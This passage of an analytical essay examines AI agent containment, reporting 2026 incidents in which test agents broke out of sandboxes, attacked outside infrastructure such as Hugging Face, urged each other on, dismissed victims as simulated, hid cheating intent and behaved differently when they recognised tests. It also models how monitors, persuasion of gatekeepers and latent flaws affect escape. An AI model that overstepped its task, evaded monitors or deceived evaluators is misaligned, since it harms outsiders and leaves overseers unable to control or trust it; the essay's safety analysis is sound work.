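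That calculation may overestimate how long AI developers will need. An airline needs decades to replace its fleet, whereas a company can change a firewall rule on every machine in an afternoon. A company can also repeat an accident as often as it likes, as Anthropic did in its reruns, while an airline can't repeat a crash to see whether a different checklist would have prevented it. Companies can also use AI to test their sandboxes continuously. If learning depends on the number of trials rather than on elapsed time, AI developers might make the progress that took aviation half a century in a few years.

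But the repair is only one step, and often the quickest. OpenAI rebuilt its package server in about a day without understanding how agents had used it, and the agents had escaped again within three days. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months, and a fast repair couldn't help until someone noticed. Dulac and colleagues point out that most software-related accidents stem from a misunderstanding about what the software was supposed to do. Anthropic and Irregular had such a misunderstanding about internet access, so a test of whether the machines did what Irregular intended would have passed.

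A program that tries to reach the internet before each run, and blocks the run if it succeeds, could make openings like those at Irregular rare within months. Somebody would need the authority to keep it switched on when it delays a release. The failures at OpenAI between May and July would take longer to fix, because they depended on whether a warning reached the right person and whether that person understood it. Airlines and nuclear plants took years to get good at handling warnings, and faster software does little to shorten that process.

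## Whether a more capable system turns small errors into escapes

Even a careful company will leave a few flaws in its sandboxes. The danger from those flaws depends on how likely an agent is to find them, so flaws that do no harm for years with one generation of models may let the next generation escape within days.

### A model of the search

Suppose that a sandbox has k latent flaws, any one of which would let an agent out. The company makes n attempts at its tests, and in each attempt the agent has a chance q of finding any given flaw. The agent misses one flaw with probability 1 − q and misses all k of them with probability (1 − q)^k. All n attempts miss everything with probability (1 − q)^(kn), so the chance of at least one discovery is

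P = 1 − (1 − q)^(kn).

The table works this out for 10,000 attempts.

| Chance of finding a given flaw in one attempt (q) | Five flaws | One flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 5% | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 39% | about 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 99% | about 63% |

Fixing four of the five flaws removes about four fifths of the risk from the weakest agent, but only about a third of the risk from the strongest. With one flaw left, the company would have to cut the strongest agent's attempts from 10,000 to about 500 to bring the risk down to 5 per cent.

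The expected number of discoveries is k × n × q. When this number is far below one, it roughly equals the risk, so fixing half the flaws halves the risk. When it is well above one, some discovery is almost certain, and a company can fix most of its flaws while barely reducing the risk. Fixing sandbox flaws may therefore work against weaker agents but hardly help against stronger ones.

Capability can also raise k. A weak agent can escape only through a flaw that is sufficient on its own, while a stronger one may combine two flaws that are harmless separately. Five such flaws make ten possible pairs. The hacking group Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's business email by combining an old key with a faulty check, neither of which would have been enough alone.

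### What the model leaves out

The formula treats attempts as independent, but copies of one model share knowledge and blind spots. If one copy can't find a flaw because it doesn't understand the software, the other 9,999 probably can't either, so the true risk is lower than the formula's estimate. Agents that share what they find can raise the risk above that estimate. At OpenAI, an agent could start from another agent's discovery instead of from nothing.

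The model also stops at the discovery, and an escape usually takes several more steps. Suppose that it takes five, and that at each one the operators have a one-in-five chance of noticing the agent and stopping it. The agent then gets through with probability

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

An agent that needs only two steps gets through 64 per cent of the time. A more capable agent may find a shorter route or be harder to detect at each step, so greater capability can help with this part of the escape too.

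Finally, some agents don't look for a way out at all. If only one attempt in 100 involves a search, the 99 per cent in the table falls to about 5 per cent, the same as if the agent were 100 times worse at finding flaws. But one in 100 may be too optimistic for current models on hard tasks. About a fifth of Mythos 5's runs at AISI contained unsanctioned actions, though none of those was an attempt to break out of the sandbox.

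Nobody has measured q for a real sandbox, and the values in the table are only examples. But there is a good deal of evidence about which way q is moving.

### How quickly agents are getting better at finding flaws

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models easily escaped from containers, a common kind of sandbox, when the containers were misconfigured. It also found that models at first failed to exploit the hardest known flaws, but that a model announced in April 2026 exploited every one at least once.

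Finding a flaw that nobody knows about is harder, but AI systems got much better at it in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that several were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

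Some of these finds would have been useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that has a good reputation for security and is used by billions of devices. The model built a working attack that would have let someone forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

Few of the finds seem to be false alarms. According to Anthropic, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of almost 38,000 candidate flaws by 2 November and confirmed 94 per cent of those they checked. Maintainers had patched 629. The confirmed share could be different among the unchecked candidates.

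Mozilla's results with its Firefox browser come closest to a measurement of q. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the first search had presumably already removed some of the easier flaws. If q did rise about tenfold from one model to the next, two such increases would take an agent from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

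A browser is a much larger target than a well-designed sandbox, so Firefox's total is a poor guide to how many flaws a sandbox has. But OpenAI's package server, which OpenAI was relying on as a barrier, had at least eight flaws.

Public counts of software flaws have also risen steeply. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. The total for 2025 was 48,150, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). That article also quotes a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, who attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's flaws to Anthropic, about half a per cent, so the rise does not depend on one company's restricted model. These totals are a poor measure of q, however, because many more people are now searching, so n has risen too.

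### Finding a flaw and using it

Attackers have used only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 per cent of all disclosed flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar share for flaws that AI discovered. It also reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for the time being, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

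The steady share is somewhat reassuring, but doubling the total still doubles the number of exploited flaws, to roughly 1,400 instead of 670. The share also depends as much on what attackers need as on what AI can do. A criminal who can buy a stolen password has no reason to use a difficult new flaw, but an agent in a well-sealed sandbox may have no easier option.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws is much higher than Google's.

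Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, not to "a flood of new zero-days". Most of these attackers therefore seem to be using flaws that defenders could already have known about. Google's researchers think AI may be helping attackers compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who has not installed it.

An AI research agent found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more groups followed within a week. Verizon found that such flaws typically take six weeks to fix. That delay is an ordinary error, if it is an error at all, but it is much less safe than it used to be. Delay is also a risk inside a sandbox, where OpenAI's agents took over a machine through a Linux flaw that had only recently become public.

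The evidence that capability makes small errors more dangerous is fairly strong for slow patching and careless settings. There is also strong evidence that AI can find many more unknown flaws, but less evidence that attackers or agents often use them. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case of agents using unknown flaws.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. Experts had trusted this cryptography more than any program, since programmers make mistakes. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself rather than in the programs that use it, so they have been there from the start.

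They were latent flaws in the strictest sense. They could have existed even with every setting correct and every update installed, so no check for misconfigurations could have found them. Decades of failed attacks by human cryptographers had shown only that people were very unlikely to find a way in. The two companies write that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. By that standard, a system that has survived only human attempts has earned less trust against AI.

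The findings published in July were less serious. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on every day. The companies have not given exact dates for the discoveries, so this advance may have taken less time than the gap between the announcements suggests.

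A sandbox depends on cryptography to check who is logging in, confirm that software updates are genuine, and keep traffic private on shared networks. Storm-0558 had to steal a key before it could forge logins. An agent that could break the mathematics behind such a key might be able to forge logins without stealing the key.

The statement does not establish that agents can now do this. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. An attack can be a mathematical advance and still need far more computing power than any agent in a sandbox could get. It is also unclear from the statement how much of the work the models did without the researchers. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their systems to them by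 mid-2027.

In the search model, the announcement matters mostly for k, the number of flaws left in the sandbox. A company may believe it has removed every flaw, but it can't know that k is zero if even the most closely studied parts can contain undiscovered weaknesses.

### People as a way out

An agent doesn't have to find a technical flaw if it can persuade somebody to let it out. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 in a few role-plays that became known as the AI-box experiment. He played an AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who decided whether to release it. Some gatekeepers released it, although they had been confident they would not.

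Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, cite Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment as showing that an AI which only answers questions could still manipulate the people around it. The experiment is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but a few games are weak evidence for it. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. The gatekeepers were volunteers, and releasing an imaginary AI has few consequences. Yudkowsky, who played the AI, is human, so the games don't measure how persuasive an AI would be.

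There is now much better evidence on how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

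The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters, and the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many more points AI moved opinions than each group did.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 5.9 |
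| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, on topics they had chosen | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further eight hours with a tool that let them study and practise against the AI | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Slowing it down also cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

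In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This matters for containment because participants acted instead of only reporting a change of opinion.

Still, giving away 20 pence is very different from opening a firewall. An engineer who supervises a test has rules to follow, could lose their job, and knows that the other party is an AI. The study's participants were volunteers in an online survey who conversed with strangers only in writing. In the one comparable case from 2026, the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure during AISI's test refused its code, but one refusal is very little evidence about how often people would refuse.

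An agent also needs to succeed only once. The search model also applies to people, with n as the number of conversations and q as the chance that a given conversation ends with someone opening a connection. Survey averages are a poor guide to q, because it depends on the most easily persuaded member of staff on a bad day.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had gone too, but people had already given the money. This fading is reassuring about elections but not about sandboxes, since an engineer only has to stay persuaded long enough to change a setting.

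The result with the slowed AI suggests a partial remedy: limiting how much a contained system can write to its supervisors. Lampson proposed limiting the rate of a leak for similar reasons, and Yampolskiy has suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. Either limit makes the system less useful. Even the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by almost ten points.

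### A theorem about harmful programs

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containment is impossible in principle. If they are right, none of these probabilities would matter much in the long run. Their argument uses Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Their proof works by contradiction. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, the checker always reports correctly whether running the program would harm people. Now take any program T, running where it can't affect the outside world, and build a larger program that does two things in order:

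1. It runs T.
2. If T stops, it does something harmful.

The larger program harms people exactly when T stops, so a perfect check of whether it is harmful would also show whether T stops. Since T could be any program, a perfect checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, and therefore can't exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. Under those assumptions, predicting what it will do would be as hard as predicting what every possible program will do.

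*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies risks to humanity's survival, accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. The proof rules out a single test that works for every program, but it does not stop engineers from proving that a particular program is safe, and they have already proved such things about an operating system. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

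Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a system limited enough to verify would be too limited to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that even the hard problems people care about are not arbitrary, so solving them should not require the ability to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that an approximate checker could have any error rate above zero, however small. Most safety engineers already work with error rates above zero and ask how large they are.

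CSER is right about what the theorem proves, but its design suggestion fits today's agents badly. An agent with a command line can write and run any program, and much of its value comes from that ability.

But operators may not have to predict the agent. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if a control strategy can block its harmful actions and allow all the others, and sorting actions that precisely requires a perfect checker. A sandbox can instead block everything except a short list of requests, including many that would have been harmless. Its operators then need to know what the sandbox does, not what the agent is thinking. Engineers can prove things about the kind of small, fixed program that would enforce such a list.

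Such a proof would hold however capable the agent was, provided its assumptions about the hardware and cryptography were true. It would not cover an engineer who decided to open a connection by hand.

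## Whether AI defenders and better-behaved models make up the difference

A more capable agent will find more ways out of a given sandbox, but containment could keep up if sandboxes and agents' behaviour both improve fast enough. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in a sandbox before an agent under test encounters them, and developers can train models not to go beyond their task.

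### Searching the sandbox first

Defenders can read the sandbox's source code and settings, start searching before the agent arrives and continue for as long as they like. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its software, supporting services and configuration, and wants this testing to become continuous. It says gaps often appear through human error or through several small, seemingly unrelated changes. A nightly search would soon catch a forgotten firewall rule that could go unnoticed for months between yearly audits.

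To see how much a search could help, take a sandbox with five flaws, and suppose that each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding any given flaw. Defenders make 50,000 attempts with a model as good as the agent, and then the agent makes 10,000. The chance that the defenders miss a given flaw is

(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.007.

The agent's chance of finding a way out then depends almost entirely on repairs.

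| Share of discovered flaws that defenders repair | Chance that the agent finds at least one flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| One tenth | 98.5% |
| Nine tenths | 29% |
| All | 2% |

By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in ten of the confirmed flaws from Anthropic's searches. A sandbox's owner can do better, because it can disconnect a faulty server without waiting for a patch. But somebody then has to accept running the tests without that server.

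The calculation also assumes that the defenders' model is as good as the agent. A company testing its newest model has usually searched the sandbox for flaws with an older one. If the older model is ten times worse at finding flaws, the agent still has about a 91 per cent chance of finding one after the defenders have made 50,000 attempts and repaired everything they found. Ten times as many attempts would bring that chance back to 2 per cent, provided that the older model can find those flaws at all. The company could search with the new model instead, but then it would be asking an untested system to attack the barriers meant to contain it.

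Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the journalist Casey Newton on a similar difficulty with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to search for flaws. Newton called the project's premise "deeply uncomfortable" because it requires companies to build dangerous models to protect people from them.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. According to the security company PromptArmor, when Hugging Face tried to use American models to analyse the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* also reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A filter that blocks requests about hacking will block some defenders too, unless the developer can quickly make exceptions for them.

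### What a proof about software covers

A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of flaws in a program, whereas searching for flaws can't show that none are left. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can communicate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4's code, about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as its specification requires. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

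If the proof's assumptions hold, no input can make the kernel break its specification, however many an agent tries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had hackers attack an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. The hackers started with control of one program on its computer, much as an agent starts inside a sandbox, and could not reach the flight controls. They were human and had limited time, so the proof is better evidence than the test.

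The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as their designers describe. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that let a program read data that the operating system should have kept from it. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code were correct, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some versions. The standard proofs do not cover how long operations take, so they do not rule out some of the covert channels that worried Lampson.

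Configuration matters even more for the lapses of 2026. A proof shows that the kernel enforces the permissions people have set, but not that those permissions are wise. If an engineer gives a sandbox a route to the internet, even a perfect kernel will let the traffic through. A verified kernel would not have prevented the lapses at Irregular. At OpenAI, a verified kernel could have made it harder for agents to take over the machine beneath their sandbox, but they also had a way out through flaws in the package server, which OpenAI had deliberately let them send requests to.

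Verifying the whole package server would be much harder. The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI may greatly reduce this work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a page on the company's security research, lists a project in which language models are making formal verification feasible "at a much larger scale". Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof, because a small, separate program can check every step.

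People still have to decide what the specification should require. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and a specification written under the same misunderstanding would have led to a valid proof of the wrong property. For now, verification is most promising for small programs, such as one that filters a sandbox's requests.

### Monitors that did not cover the tests

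OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach, and says that its production safeguards would have made the attack much less likely. After the incident, it built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the same instructions and supporting software as customers' models could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, on some of the July transcripts. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

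How much a day's warning would have helped depends on exactly when it came. On 9 July, agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, about 44 hours before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert 30 hours before they obtained that data could have protected Hugging Face, but it would have come about 14 hours too late for Modal's customer.

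People also have to act on alerts. The staff who received an alert on 27 June let the run continue, and on 19 July responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule might have stopped the June run, but the responders had already traced the activity to a test and might have considered that a good enough explanation.

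How people respond to a monitor's alarms depends partly on how many are false. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved break-ins. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 100 would have produced about 1,400 false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would have produced about 14, few enough for staff to investigate each one.

The hundredfold reduction might not have made the incident a hundredth as bad. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and a hundredth of that is seven. Seven could have been enough, because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and a single agent found the first way to make the company's servers disclose secrets. But the July agents drew each other into the attack, and seven agents scattered among tens of thousands might never have come into contact.

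OpenAI compared its production set-up with the short, generic instructions it normally gives research models under test. The production classifiers would have blocked the test itself, but better instructions could have made an attack on outsiders less likely while probably keeping most of the test's value. A model told to stay within its task can still attack the program it has been assigned.

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents by its staff, but not these evaluations. Runs in which models were instructed to attack, with the fewest filters, were therefore monitored less than everyday programming. Existing tools might have been enough, which supports the optimistic view, but one of the best-funded AI companies made the ordinary error of not using them where they were most needed. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and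 evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

The same tools may not work as well on later models. In July the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A monitor that reads such reasoning is much less useful if models write less of it down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests.

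The developers' own results support this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in the model's system card, which show that it is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. We therefore can't assume that OpenAI's claim about the July agents also holds for its newer models.

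Interpretability might fill the gap. Researchers in this field inspect the internal activity that produces a model's writing, instead of reading the writing itself. Anthropic's team has had some success translating this activity into ordinary language, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools. But Lindsey, who wrote the update for the team, says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution deserves weight because the people who build the tools have reason to want them to succeed.

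### Whether newer models stop themselves

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a lot depends on whether newer models respect boundaries they could cross.

In July Anthropic saw some reason for hope in its first set of incidents. Of the three models involved, only the newest stopped after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but it had not run a controlled comparison.

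Later evidence weakened the pattern. In Anthropic's reruns, the research model seldom stopped as it had the first time. The fourth incident, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added in September, doesn't fit the pattern either. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the oldest of the four models. That model broke into a stranger's machine, but it tried harder to give up than Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 did.

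AISI's results are a more serious problem for the hopeful reading. Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7, but that did not make it safe, and it took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued. AISI found such actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models had been equally prone to them, a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but they were not quite independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Even so, Mythos 5 was probably more prone to unsanctioned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol.

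AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a false belief about its surroundings can't explain everything it did. The paper also found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

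Developers knew about some of these habits before the incidents. Anthropic identifies motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two alignment problems behind its lapses and AISI's. It had described both in earlier system cards but had not trained them away by the time of the incidents.

Other agents can also pressure an agent into abandoning its restraint. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was unethical, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.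 A model that stops reliably when it works alone may still need that training before it works near other agents.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. But the two organisations disagree about whether this apparent improvement comes from better training or from the models noticing that they were being tested.

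A fall in visible misbehaviour can also overstate how much a model has improved. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training for writing about cheating in its reasoning. Openly stated cheating became rare, but the model kept cheating and hid its intent.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Transformer reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its "most aligned" model when it came out in 2025, was also far better than earlier models at recognising tests. That made it hard to tell whether the model behaved well in general or only when it suspected it was being tested.

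A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be one of two kinds. A good model never crosses a boundary, while a bad one crosses it in a fifth of the cases where it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. The model then passes 20 tests in a row. If it can't recognise tests, a bad model would pass them all with probability

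0.8^20 ≈ 0.012,

so the chance that the model is good rises from 50 to about 99 per cent. If a bad model would recognise nine tests out of ten, it crosses the boundary in only 2 per cent of tests. It then passes all 20 with probability

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67,

and the chance that the model is good rises only to about 60 per cent. Another 20 clean tests of the same sort would raise it to about 69 per cent.

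In the hacking tests of 2026, by contrast, believing that nothing was real made models more reckless. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing this behaviour as play-acting, because a model that accepts bad reasons for believing that its victims are simulated could also do so outside a test. Bad behaviour is therefore still a warning when a model recognises that it is being tested, even though good behaviour under those conditions is only weakly reassuring.

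Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. In a case study, four models from 2025 all did little better than guessing at distinguishing the tool's transcripts from real coding sessions. Later models may be better at it. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic has updated Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Anthropic has also shown that its audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but that is presumably easier than catching one that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

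### What would show that defence is keeping up

A company could measure its defences without waiting for an escape by hiding 100 harmless flaws, including wrong settings, in a copy of its sandbox and letting its automated search look for them. If the search found 90 and staff repaired 80 of those before the next test, the company would know which flaws its search missed and how far repairs lagged. Repeating the test with each new model as both searcher and attacker would show whether defence was keeping up with attack. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a high score could overstate the search's ability, though a falling score would still be a clear warning.

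Monitors need a similar test on incidents their designers have not seen. OpenAI improved its monitor with what it learned from the Hugging Face attack, so success on that attack is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind. How much of the system a test covers also matters. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole.

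Evidence that newer models behave better would be most convincing if several generations faced the same temptations in settings they could not distinguish from real work, and each generation crossed fewer boundaries than the last. Their records in real use would also have to improve. Outsiders can't establish this from the developers' summaries alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which the big developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or reported false results. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

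Anthropic has offered part of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes a public measure of how well people oversee its AI agents and says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If those evaluators found that fewer agents crossed boundaries while monitoring covered a larger share of runs, it would be hard to explain the improvement as models merely learning to recognise tests.

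## What the record allows one to forecast

AI companies and AISI described the incidents of 2026 in enough detail for outsiders to count them and divide by the number of tests to get a rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of tests planned for next year gives a sound forecast only if those tests resemble this year's, and the published rates already differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

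### Turning incidents into rates

In July Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six hit the same company during the same exercise, so it is safer to treat them as one incident and count three in all. With so few incidents, luck matters a lot. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing exactly k of them when λ are expected is given by the Poisson formula:

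P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

A 95 per cent range for λ excludes values that would make a count of three surprising. If λ were below 0.62, three or more incidents would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were above 8.77, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing both limits by 141,006 gives a range of 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs. The upper limit, before rounding, is 14 times the lower one.

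AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, about 8 per cent. For Mythos 5 alone, the figure was 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Similar calculations give ranges of roughly 4 to 15 per cent for all the runs and 10 to 36 per cent for Mythos 5. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left.

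AISI's 8 per cent is about 1,900 times Anthropic's one in 23,500. At least four differences contribute to the gap:

- **Access.** AISI gave its agents the internet on purpose. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude *could* have got online, and did not say how many had an open path. If only one run in 20 had one, the rate among those would be about one in 1,200.
- **Task.** AISI set long, hard exercises, and some of the prompts made them look impossible.
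- **Model.** Mythos 5 accounts for nine of AISI's ten runs. Anthropic has run cyber tests since February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 challenges, and its July account does not divide the 141,006 runs by model.
- **Counting.** Anthropic counted successful break-ins at real organisations. AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test, including attempts that failed, so Anthropic's stricter standard would have given AISI a much lower figure.

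None of these four differences has to be very large. If each changed the rate by a factor of 6.6, together they would explain the whole gap, since 6.6^4 ≈ 1,900.

AISI's figure is the better starting point for planning a hard exercise with open internet access, and Anthropic's is better for a broad mix of sandboxed exercises, but neither is a general rate at which agents escape.

The Hugging Face attack shows that it is also hard to decide what counts as one event. About 700 agents took part, and The Decoder reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. The episode adds one to the total if one counts attacks, five if one counts platforms, and about 700 if one counts agents. Counting 700 independent events would be wrong because the agents drew each other in, but counting one hides how bad the attack was. An average rate is a poor guide to this kind of risk, because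 a company whose agents can communicate may see no lapses for months and then hundreds in a weekend.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose that a company closes its open network paths and then completes n runs without a lapse. If the chance of a lapse in each run is p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set that probability to 5 per cent:

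(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a useful check on small tests. AISI saw no unsanctioned actions in its 44 runs with models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but under the rule the true rate could still be as high as 3/44, or about 7 per cent. Those models could therefore be more prone to such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took them in one of its 35 runs, and have shown none by luck.

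To support a rate below one in a million, a company would need

n ≈ 3 / 0.000001 = 3,000,000

clean runs, about 21 times as many as Anthropic reviewed in July. A single lapse among them would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. These numbers are not out of reach for a large AI company, since Anthropic's later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. But the runs have to be ones that tempt the agent. Three million easy tasks on a disconnected machine would say very little about hard tasks on a connected one.

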